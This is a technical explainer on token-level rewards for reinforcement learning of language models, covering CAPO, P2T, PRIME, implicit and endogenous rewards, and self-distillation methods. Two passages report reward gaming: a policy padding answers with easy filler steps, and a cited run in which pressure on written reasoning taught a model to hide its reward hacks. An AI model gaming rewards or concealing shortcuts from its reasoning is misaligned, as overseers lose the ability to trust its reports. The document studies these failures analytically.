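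The judge didn't need the reference solution. In a separate pair of Qwen runs, the policy averaged 38.0% when the judge had the solution and 37.9% when it didn't. Yang and colleagues' corrector did need one, but it was a small model working on problems it had repeatedly failed, whereas a 72-billion-parameter judge can probably solve many of CAPO's training problems by itself.

### When easy steps pay better than right answers

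Xie and colleagues argue that judging whether a step is correct is harder to exploit than predicting future success. A policy can still exploit these judgements. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with an outcome weight of 2 and four different process weights. The figures are averages over the paper's three mathematics tests, on which GRPO averaged 28.8%.

| Process weight | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
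|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, % | 29.3 | 30.2 | 29.5 | 26.2 |

The first three are too close to rank with confidence, but a weight of 5 was clearly harmful. With that weight, responses grew longer and the average reward per token rose while accuracy fell. The policy had learned to write long strings of simple, correct steps that didn't lead to the answer.

The normalization explains how this can pay. A token in a correct step of a failed rollout has a reward of zero, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean is negative. Let $s$ be the share of the group's tokens that belong to successful rollouts and $f$ the share that belong to wrong steps in failed ones. If the successful rollouts have no marked steps, the mean is $W_{\text{whole}}\,s-W_{\text{process}}\,f$, and harmless steps in failed rollouts gain probability when

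$$W_{\text{process}}\,f>W_{\text{whole}}\,s.$$

In the baker example, $s$ is 0.5 and $f$ is 0.25. With a process weight of 1 the mean is +0.75, but with a weight of 5 it is −0.25, so "8 + 8 = 16" gets a positive advantage in a solution that has already gone wrong. An even easier step, such as a restatement of the question, would get the same advantage.

The recommended weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. When no rollout succeeds, $s$ is zero and any process weight rewards harmless filler. The process reward that lets CAPO learn from failed groups also creates this incentive, which should matter most on hard problems and early in training. Xie and colleagues find that step rewards are of little use early on, when correct steps often don't lead to a correct answer. They become more useful later, when many rollouts have the same outcome and differ mainly in the quality of their reasoning.

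With the recommended weights, CAPO's responses were also longer than GRPO's and the reward per token rose, but so did accuracy, so longer responses alone are not a sign of gaming. Distinguishing gaming from real improvement requires an independent check of the answers.

### Dividing a step's score among its tokens

CAPO penalizes every token in a wrong step equally, so in "12 - 5 = 8" the 12 gets the same penalty as the incorrect 8. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces P2T, which divides a step's score among its tokens according to how much each one influences that score. P2T takes the score from a trained process reward model instead of a written critique.

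The influence of a token is the amount by which the step's score would change if a meaningless token stood in its place:

$$I_i=R(E)-R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}).$$

Here $E$ is the list of embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the reward model, and $\varnothing$ is the null token. P2T uses the padding token, which almost never occurs within a solution. Computing this directly would take one run of the reward model per token. P2T estimates all the influences at once from the gradient of the score:

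$$I_i\approx\nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_i-e_\varnothing).$$

The gradient measures how the score responds to a small change in the token's embedding $e_i$, and the bracket is the change that the replacement would make. With two-dimensional embeddings, a token at (0.6, 0.2), a null token at (0.1, 0.4) and a gradient of (2, −1), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2. One forward and one backward pass through the reward model give the gradients for all tokens. The estimate would be exact if the score changed linearly between the two embeddings, which is unlikely over such a large distance.

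The final reward for a token in step $s$ is

$$R_i=R_s+\eta\,w_iR_s,\qquad w_i=\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j\in s}|I_j|},$$

with $\eta=0.5$. P2T adds this number to the token's ordinary GRPO advantage.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% accuracy on seven mathematics tests with GRPO alone, 50.6% when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8% with P2T. The uneven division therefore accounts for 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained.

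That gain is surprisingly large for such a small change in the rewards. If a wrong step has 40 tokens and a score of −1, and one token has 30% of the total influence, that token gets −1.15 and the others average −1.01. Halving $\eta$ should halve this difference, yet accuracy fell only to 53.5%, and doubling $\eta$ gave 53.2%. Several runs between 53% and 54% make it less likely that the gain over equal division is a fluke. But if unequal rewards are the cause, it is odd that the size of the difference hardly matters once it is above zero, and the paper doesn't explain this.

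A token can also influence the reward model's score without being the mistake. In "12 - 5 = 8", blanking out the 5 hides the mistake just as well as blanking out the 8, so a reward model may be equally sensitive to both. P2T also ignores the direction of the influence, so a token that raised the score of a bad step gets an extra penalty. A version that accounts for direction did worse, at 52.6%. Wu and colleagues suspect that its positive and negative terms don't balance within a step.

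The scorer's details matter as much as how the reward is divided. When the null token was an end-of-turn chat marker, accuracy was 50.3%, slightly below that of equal division. With the weakest of three reward models, it was 50.0%.

P2T beat GRPO on all the tests for every model Wu and colleagues trained with both. The average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 26.4% to 35.8%, and that of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 50.4% to 57.2%. Qwen3-1.7B gained 2.5 points when it reasoned at length and 5.2 when it didn't. In one set of training curves, P2T reached GRPO's best accuracy in a quarter to a third as many steps.

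Wu and colleagues also used six mathematics and programming tests to compare P2T with PRIME and SPRO, which both compute token rewards from the ratio of two models' probabilities.

| Training | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.3 |
| GRPO | 33.5 |
| PRIME | 36.0 |
| SPRO | 38.4 |
| GRPO with P2T | 40.7 |

P2T has an advantage in this comparison because its reward model has already learned from other data which steps are correct. PRIME trains its reward model on outcomes alone during the run, and SPRO uses no separate reward model. The comparison doesn't include CAPO, so nobody has tested written critiques against P2T with the same policy and data.

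P2T can't divide CAPO's penalties directly because its gradient requires a score that varies smoothly with the input, and CAPO's judge instead writes a list of step numbers. The judge's probability of calling a step wrong would be such a score, but neither paper tests this.

### Teaching a model to hide its faults

A penalty on what a model writes can change the writing without changing the behaviour behind it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model sometimes used reward hacks, which are shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended.

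Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

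Penalizing wrong steps in math differs from penalizing reasoning that mentions a shortcut. A shortcut works just as well when the policy doesn't mention it, so the policy can avoid the penalty by leaving it out of the reasoning. A wrong step in a calculation is usually the error itself, rather than a description of an error made elsewhere. If the policy omits "12 - 5 = 8" but still uses 8 as the result, its final answer will still be wrong and it will miss the outcome reward.

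Still, the two cases overlap. In CAPO, a wrong answer with a marked step gets −1 on that step's tokens, while a wrong answer with no visible working may leave the judge nothing to mark. A policy that is likely to fail can therefore reduce its penalty by skipping the doubtful step or wording it too vaguely to be called wrong. CAPO's longer responses suggest that the policy didn't drop all its working, but we can't tell from length whether it left out the steps it was most likely to get wrong.

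The risk is probably greater for models that reason at length, because they often try an approach that fails and then abandon it. CAPO's judge doesn't list errors in a solution it finds correct, so a mistake that the policy corrected there isn't penalized. In a failed solution, however, the judge may mark the corrected mistake along with the one that caused the failure, and the policy can avoid that penalty by no longer writing out its failed attempts.

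## Token rewards from the ratio of two models' probabilities

A judge has to write its verdict before a program can turn it into rewards. A language model can also act as a reward model without writing anything, through the log-ratio of its token probabilities to a second model's. The second model is usually an earlier copy of the first, so the reward measures how much training has raised or lowered the token's probability. (The ratio can also compare one model's predictions with and without the answer in its input.)

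### From the best policy back to the reward

Standard RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For a prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

As with a single choice of token, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by an exponential of the reward, now over whole responses:

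$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, solve this for the reward,

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

and substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy affects only the KL divergence, which is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise.

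The formula for $r$ gives the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, from the best policy and the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with the log-ratio. The constant cancels there because both responses answer the same prompt. The trained policy and its reference model then form an implicit reward model, which lacks the separate scoring layer of an explicit one.

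### One term for each token

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the policy has to write only the last sum of the baker problem, "7 + 8". The reference model starts with 7 or 8 (50% each), then writes a plus sign (80%) or a minus sign (20%), and always ends with 8. Only "7 + 8" earns a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 1.

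| Token | Reference model | Best policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 70.4% | +0.34 |
| + | 80% | 91.6% | +0.14 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The terms add up to 0.48, and adding the constant $\log Z$, which is 0.52, gives the correct reward of 1. For "8 + 8" the terms are −0.52, 0 and 0, so adding $\log Z$ gives 0. The credit for each token is also sensible, since the three tokens of the right answer have advantages of +0.4, +0.2 and 0 under the reference model.

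Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove in *From r to Q* that, for the best policy, each term equals the token's own reward plus the change in a value function, which is the form of potential-based shaping. They also used a model trained with DPO to score the tokens in two summaries of a post about a job offer. One summary contained two planted errors, a salary of 250k and a management position, and the low scores were on those errors. This is a single example, and they call for larger studies.

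### Why a correct sum can hide wrong terms

These guarantees hold for the exact best policy. Training compares whole responses, so it constrains only the sum of each response's token rewards. Suppose the data has one comparison, in which "7 + 8" beats "8 + 8". The loss depends on the difference between the two totals, which is 1 in the example above. A model that scores the right answer 0, 0, 0 and the wrong one 0, −1, 0 has the same difference and so the same loss, but it gives the penalty to the plus sign instead of the incorrect first 8.

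To give that score, the model must lower the probability of a plus sign after the wrong 8 from 80% to 29%. The probability of a minus sign then rises to 71%, so "8 − 8" gets a total of +1.26, more than the right answer. A label for "8 − 8" would reveal the mistake. If the totals were right for every possible response, the terms would have to be right too, because the probabilities of whole responses determine those of their tokens. But a real data set covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, and how the model divides credit in the rest depends on how it generalises.

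The size of $\beta$ matters even for a perfect fit. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that the running total up to token $t$ equals

$$\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid x,y_{\le t}\big],$$

where $r$ is the model's score for the whole response. This lies between the average and the best score among the reference model's continuations, and a small $\beta$ moves it towards the best. They consider this an advantage, because an average over a few samples can miss rare successes. However, their experiments use a $\beta$ of 0.05. With scores of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, a prefix with an 80% chance of success then has a value of 0.99, and one with a 1% chance still has 0.77. A token that ruins the policy's chances would lose 0.22 instead of 0.79.

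Yuan and colleagues also showed that preference pairs aren't necessary. They trained their scoring model on single responses marked right or wrong, using the total log-ratio as the log-odds that a response is right. Labelling steps by sampling continuations, as in Math-Shepherd, took 38.8 times as much computation as training on outcomes, yet the model trained on outcomes was better at picking the best of several solutions. Adding step labels didn't improve it.

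### PRIME

A scoring model that needs only outcomes can keep learning while the policy trains. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built PRIME on this idea. The policy, the scoring model and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model, so every token reward is initially zero. Each round of training then has five steps:

1. The policy writes four rollouts for each of 256 prompts, and a program checks the answers.
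2. A filter removes prompts that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
3. The scoring and reference models read the remaining rollouts, and their log-ratios become the token rewards.
4. The scoring model trains on the same rollouts and their outcomes.
5. The policy trains with PPO's clipped update.

Without discounting, the advantage of token $t$ in rollout $i$ is

$$A_t=\big(R_i-\bar R_{-i}\big)+\sum_{s\ge t}\big(r_s-\bar r_{-i}\big),$$

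where $R_i$ is the outcome, $r_s$ is a token reward, and the barred terms are averages over the other rollouts for the prompt. A token is therefore credited with all the later token rewards as well as its own, unlike in RLMEC.

The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics and programming tests after 240 steps, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that started at 28.8%. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others.

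| Algorithm | Outcome reward only, % | With PRIME, % |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |

The paper reports an average of 36.9 for RLOO alone, but the seven scores average 38.1, so PRIME's lead over it is 2.9 points instead of 4.1. PRIME improved all four algorithms, which is better evidence for it than any single gain. With RLOO, it reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps that RLOO alone needed. Each step took 28% longer, according to the paper's timings, so training was about twice as fast overall.

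Keeping the scoring model up to date was essential. Cui and colleagues tried one that had trained on 500,000 extra examples and then stayed fixed. It was very accurate at first at telling right rollouts from wrong ones, but became less accurate as the policy changed, while the updated models improved. The size of the scoring model hardly mattered. With a policy of 7 billion parameters, scoring models of 3, 7 and 14 billion led to average scores of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%.

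It is less clear that the gains come from token-level credit. The rewards from token $t$ onward add up to the response's total minus the running total before $t$. Cui and colleagues tested a version that subtracts this running total from the outcome but leaves out the response's total, which is the same for every token in a rollout. It averaged 36.6%, compared with 36.0% for plain REINFORCE and 37.8% for REINFORCE with PRIME. Taken at face value, two-thirds of PRIME's gain over plain REINFORCE came from a second score for the whole answer. Wrong rollouts contribute nothing to the update in plain REINFORCE, so a learned score that penalises them would help even if its division among the tokens were meaningless. However, the differences are small enough to be partly noise, and this explanation fits the other algorithms less well because they already penalise wrong rollouts.

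The extra total also weakens a theoretical defence of PRIME. Cui and colleagues describe the token rewards as potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if a finished response has a potential of zero. In PRIME that potential is the learned total, so if the scoring model wrongly prefers some answers, the policy can gain by writing them.

### A reward in the logits of any language model

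PRIME's scoring model learns from outcomes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that this training is unnecessary, because ordinary next-token training already produces a reward. Their argument relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an expert's behaviour to infer the reward that the expert is maximising.

A language model computes a logit $f(s,a)$ for every token $a$ after a prefix $s$ and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax. In KL- or entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the best policy is also a softmax, over the Q-function (the expected total reward after choosing a token). One standard method of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the Q-function whose softmax makes the expert's text most probable. Next-token training maximises the same quantity, so the logits are a solution. The value of a prefix is then

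$$V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{f(s,a)/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the entropy term. A Q-value is the immediate reward plus the value of the next prefix $s'$, so subtracting that value leaves the reward. This is the inverse Bellman step:

$$r(s,a)=f(s,a)-V(s')=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s').$$

Li and colleagues call this the endogenous reward. When the rewards are summed over a complete response, the values cancel except for $V(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. For a given prompt, ranking responses by total reward is therefore the same as ranking them by probability.

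The mathematics is correct but does not determine the individual token rewards. Suppose the logit of 7 after "12 - 5 =" is 2 and the value of the next prefix is 1.5, so the 7 earns 0.5. Adding 1 to every logit at that next prefix changes no probability, but it raises the prefix's value to 2.5. The 7 now earns −0.5, and the following token earns 1 more than before. Both sets of logits give the same next-token training loss. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the recovered reward is unique if one takes the smallest reward that fits the data. That rule selects a single reward, but it may not measure what each token contributed.

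The argument also assumes that experts wrote the training text. Li and colleagues model the writer as the best possible policy for the true reward, apart from some randomness. Much web text falls far short of this, and repeating a misconception that is common there earns a high reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training on the endogenous reward could amplify a model's biases.

They also prove that reinforcement learning on this reward can improve on imitation. The upper bound on the gap to the expert grows in proportion to the response length instead of its square. But the bound depends on the largest error in log-probability over all prefixes and tokens, which may be very large for rare ones. They show that the gain comes only once, because a policy that is optimal for this reward can't improve further by training on a reward from its own logits.

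On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the endogenous reward of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 70.2%. The best trained reward model in the comparison scored 70.1%, and the best untrained judge scored 64.6%. But the endogenous reward scored only 56.7% in mathematics and 53.2% in code, where guessing would score 50%. Reinforcement learning with the reward raised a mathematics model's average score from 33.0% to 38.8%, but Li and colleagues report no comparison with training on outcome rewards. In the example they show, the original model drifts into nonsense and the trained one answers concisely, so some of the gain may come from ending answers at the right point.

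### Likely text is often trivial

If the reward is a token's probability, the most likely token always scores highest. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) studies this problem in open-ended writing, where a model's confidence favours safe, generic text. Suppose a model fine-tuned on good essays assigns 95% probability to a routine "the" in one place and 5% to an apt, unusual verb in another. Their log-probabilities are −0.05 and −3.0, so the verb gets a much lower reward.

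The proposed correction compares this specialist with a generalist model. If the generalist gives the two words 90% and 1%, the log-ratios are +0.05 and +1.6, which reverses their order. A further adjustment depends on the token's probability, presumably because a ratio between two tiny probabilities can be large but mean very little. The method requires a set of good texts in the right domain, fine-tuning on them, and running a second model during scoring, so the reward can no longer be taken directly from any language model.

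*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) uses a similar ratio to learn from demonstrations alone. It fine-tunes a pretrained model on example responses, then runs PPO with the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model's probabilities to the pretrained model's as the reward. PPO can therefore use prompts that have no example responses. The policy starts as the fine-tuned model, so the reward is computed on the kind of text that model produces.

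This method needs no preference labels or separately trained reward model, but it rewards anything that fine-tuning made more likely. If the demonstrations often begin with "Certainly", and fine-tuning raises that word's probability from 1% to 50%, the word gets a log-ratio reward of 3.9 whether or not the rest of the answer is good.

### Sensitivity to surface wording

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open whether an implicit reward would generalise to unfamiliar text as well as an explicit one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same preference data and loss. They tested which response each reward model scored higher. Explicit models did better on ordinary test responses and on paraphrased or translated ones. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, implicit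 models did as well or better.

An explicit model applies its scoring layer to the network's internal representation of the text, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. Training can raise an implicit model's reward for a response only by making that response's tokens more likely. A paraphrase uses different tokens, so its reward may stay the same or even fall.

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit model has to learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit one, but it never wrote a valid route itself. This is possible because the reward depends on a ratio, so raising a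 response's probability from one in a billion to two in a billion earns the same reward as raising it from 20% to 40%.

These experiments scored whole responses, but the problem is probably worse for single tokens, where errors can't average out. PRIME's constant updates should help, because the scoring model always trains on the policy's current wording. An explicit model avoids more of the problem, but unlike the ratio-based model, it can't be used right away, because its scoring layer has to be trained before its scores mean anything.

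### Training the token scores more directly

Q-RM, from *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, separates scoring from writing with a scorer that takes a prefix and a token and returns a logit for that token. A softmax over these logits defines a "discriminative policy", and the logits are linearly related to the optimal Q-function. The Hamiltonian experiment undermines part of the motivation for this separation, because it shows that one model can judge well without learning to write. Q-RM might still help by relying less on surface wording. It needs a separate training stage on preference pairs, and would need new pairs to stay current as the policy changes.

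*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the log-ratio but trains it on every prefix instead of only on the complete response. Its model, IPVRM, averages the log-ratios up to each token and learns to predict the final outcome from that average. A prefix that occurs in both right and wrong rollouts gets both labels, which pushes its score towards the chance of success. In the earlier example, "8" alone would be labelled a failure, so the model could no longer delay the penalty until the plus sign.

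They compared five kinds of scoring model on two tasks. One was choosing the best of several solutions, measured by how often the chosen solution was correct. The other was finding the first wrong step in a solution, measured by the F1 score, which is low if a model misses errors or flags correct solutions.

| Scoring model | Qwen3-0.6B, choosing | Qwen3-0.6B, finding errors | Qwen3-8B, choosing | Qwen3-8B, finding errors |
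|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, outcome labels | 25.1 | 25.4 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| Log-ratio, DPO | 26.3 | 27.8 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Endogenous reward | 21.2 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 30.8 |
| Q-RM | 27.1 | 38.2 | 47.3 | 45.3 |
| IPVRM | 28.1 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 45.6 |

For the small model, the two ordinary log-ratio scorers choose solutions nearly as well as Q-RM but are much worse at finding errors. This would be expected if their total scores are roughly right but the individual token scores are not. The solutions in the error-finding test also have a different format from the training data, so part of the gap may again come from sensitivity to surface form. With 8 billion parameters, the error-finding gap is only about three points.

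Gao and colleagues then trained policies, and their results also provide a separate test of PRIME. The figures are average percent accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcomes only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| REINFORCE with Q-RM | 13.7 | 33.4 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| GRPO with IPVRM | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
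| DistRL with IPVRM | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

PRIME beats GRPO by less than a point on the Qwen models and does worse than GRPO on the Llama models. Q-RM finds errors well but doesn't improve results here, although its run used a different algorithm from the GRPO baseline. IPVRM clearly improves results on the Qwen models but barely does on the others. DistRL adds updates for likely tokens that the policy didn't choose, which the log-ratio can score without new rollouts.

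IPVRM needs only outcome labels. But the chance of success from a prefix depends on the policy that continues it, so the scorer has to keep training on fresh rollouts, as PRIME's does. Training also still differs from use, because IPVRM learns averages over prefixes while the policy update uses the change in the undivided sum, which is again the log-ratio of a single token. Gao and colleagues therefore describe this log-ratio as a local shaping signal, not as a change in the probability of success, and keep the checked outcome in the policy's reward.

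## Token rewards from a model that has seen the answer

A log-ratio reward can also come from one model in two contexts. In on-policy self-distillation, the policy writes a rollout from the problem alone, and a copy of the policy then rescores every token with privileged information, such as the reference solution, in its input. A token that becomes much less likely when the solution is included may well be a mistake. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) introduced a version called OPSD. In the same month, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced SDPO, which can also use feedback such as error messages.

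### Scoring the same token twice

If $z$ is the privileged information, $\pi_T$ the scoring copy and $\pi_\theta$ the policy, the score of token $y_t$ is

$$r_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here are some invented probabilities for the baker's wrong solution, "12 - 5 = 8. 8 + 8 = 16."

| Token | Without the solution | With the solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
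| each of "12 - 5 =" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 8, the result of the first sum | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.30 |
| 8, copied into the second sum | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.46 |
| each of "+ 8 =" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.86 |
| each full stop | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

This closely resembles RLMEC in structure, since RLMEC's rewriter also scores a finished rollout in one pass with the reference solution in its input. But Zhao and colleagues relate OPSD to earlier work on distillation, and there is no sign that it was based on RLMEC.

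The two methods differ mainly in how they treat harmless but unusual words. RLMEC subtracts a fixed 0.5 from a probability, so a word with a probability of 5% would look like an error. It avoids this by training the rewriter to copy whatever is correct. Self-distillation needs no such training because it subtracts the policy's own log-probability, so a word with a probability of 5% both with and without the solution scores zero. The rewriter also has the whole rollout in its input, whereas the scoring copy usually has only the tokens before the one it scores.

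Unlike RLMEC's scores, which stay within a narrow range, a log-ratio has no lower limit. If seeing the solution cut the probability of the first 8 from 20% to 0.002%, the score would be −9.2, and that one token could dominate the update.

### When the score is credit

With the right kind of privileged information, a score like this would measure exactly how much a token contributes. Let $V$ be the policy's chance of success before a token and $V'$ its chance after. Bayes' rule gives the token's probability among rollouts that go on to succeed, and among those that go on to fail:

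$$P(y_t\mid\text{success})=P(y_t)\,\frac{V'}{V},\qquad P(y_t\mid\text{failure})=P(y_t)\,\frac{1-V'}{1-V}.$$

All the probabilities here are conditional on the prefix. Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{P(y_t\mid\text{success})}{P(y_t\mid\text{failure})}=\log\frac{V'}{1-V'}-\log\frac{V}{1-V}.$$

The right-hand side is the change in the log-odds of success. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to keep a running estimate of $V$ along a rollout.

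Suppose that after "12 - 5 =" the policy writes 7 in 80% of rollouts and 8 in 20%. It succeeds 90% of the time after the 7, and 10% of the time after the 8 because it sometimes notices the mistake. Its chance of success before it writes either digit is 74%.

| Token | Probability given success | Probability given failure | Log-ratio | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 30.8% | +1.15 | 0.9 |
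| 8 | 2.7% | 69.2% | −3.24 | 0.1 |

The log-odds were +1.05 before the choice. Adding the log-ratios gives +2.20 and −2.20, which are the log-odds of 0.9 and 0.1.

The probabilities given success are also a good target for training. Tan and Hong (2026) prove in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* that moving the model's next-token probabilities a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards them at one prefix raises the chance of success from there by $\eta$ times the variance of the next tokens' success rates, divided by $V$. In the example, the variance is 0.102, so moving all the way raises the chance of success from 0.74 to 0.88. If every next token were equally good, the variance would be zero and the chance of success would not change.

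### What a hint leaves out

Self-distillation departs from this ideal in two ways. The less serious one is that it compares the hinted probability with the policy's ordinary probability instead of the probability given failure. Even if the hint were equivalent to success, the score would then be $\log V'-\log V$, the change in the log-probability of success, which is +0.20 for the 7 and −2.00 for the 8. The signs are right, but OPPO adds these scores to the log-odds, which would give a chance of success of 0.78 after the 7 and 0.28 after the 8, when the true values are 0.9 and 0.1.

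The more serious departure is that the scoring copy is conditioned on a hint rather than on success. Like RLMEC's rewriter, it may give valid steps lower scores because the reference solution takes a different route. The hint can also make the scoring copy assign high probability to steps that the policy can't manage without it. For example, with the answer in its input, the scoring copy may favour writing "15" immediately, but a policy without the answer may guess wrong if it skips the working. The prompt that contains the hint can also change the style of the text as well as its content.

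*From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score is the amount by which a token raises the log-probability of the hint, provided that the model's probabilities with and without the hint are consistent with a single joint distribution over responses and hints. Training doesn't guarantee this consistency. If the hint is just "this attempt succeeded", the score is the change in the log-probability of success. If the hint is a reference solution or an error message, a token scores well for making that text easier to predict, whether or not it helps to solve the problem.

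### The score as a target to match

The most direct use of the scoring copy is to train the policy to reproduce its probabilities without the hint. OPSD does this for the whole vocabulary at each position of a rollout, by minimising

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \pi_T(a)\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}.$$

Unlike RLMEC's penalties, this target also specifies a replacement for a wrong token. In the hard version of the baker problem, the policy gives 8 a probability of 60%, 6 a probability of 30% and the correct 7 only 5%. If the scoring copy gives the 7 a probability of 98% and the others 1% each, the push on each logit is the scoring copy's probability minus the policy's: +0.93 for the 7, −0.59 for the 8 and −0.29 for the 6. The target therefore also serves the purpose of RLMEC's imitation term, without needing a written correction. Zhao and colleagues also tried a reward based only on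 the score of the token that the policy wrote. The 4-billion-parameter policy then solved 82.1% of problems on one contest and 57.3% on another at least once in eight attempts, compared with 84.1% and 60.0% when they used the full vocabulary.

The scoring copy in OPSD is the initial policy, kept fixed during training. It runs in "thinking mode", in which Qwen3 models reason at length, while the policy generates its training rollouts with that mode off. The two therefore differ in style as well as information. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average divergence was 0.79 on style words such as "wait" and "maybe" but only 0.06 on mathematical words. OPSD caps each vocabulary entry's contribution to keep style from dominating the update. In a test on the smallest model, the cap prevented a collapse.

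The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics contests, with thinking mode on. "Peak" takes the best checkpoint for each contest separately.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, peak | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, peak | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

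OPSD was clearly better than GRPO for the smallest model. For the other two, its lead is less than a point and depends on choosing checkpoints by their test scores. After 100 steps, OPSD scored below GRPO's peak, but that comparison favors GRPO, and the paper doesn't give GRPO's scores at a fixed step. The stronger argument for OPSD is that it needs less generated text. It used one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000.

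Zhao and colleagues warn, however, that accuracy can collapse after more than 100 steps. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that OPSD made five Qwen3 and OLMo thinking models worse on long reasoning traces.

SDPO is designed for tasks where the environment returns feedback as well as a grade. If a program crashes, the scoring copy gets the error message. If another rollout for the same problem succeeded, the scoring copy gets that rollout as a sample solution, so SDPO doesn't need a reference solution. In one example, the policy writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". Rescoring with this feedback gives strongly negative scores where the range is wrong and near-zero scores elsewhere.

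The scoring copy also changes during training. With an exact copy of the current policy, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% before training diverged. A frozen copy of the starting model reached 48.8%, and a slowly moving average of the policy reached 49.3%.

On 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest questions, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%. An improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%, and SDPO matched this with a quarter as many rollouts. The policy appears to have been trained and tested on the same problems, with half of each problem's tests providing the feedback, so these scores measure how well it learned those problems and may not carry over to new ones.

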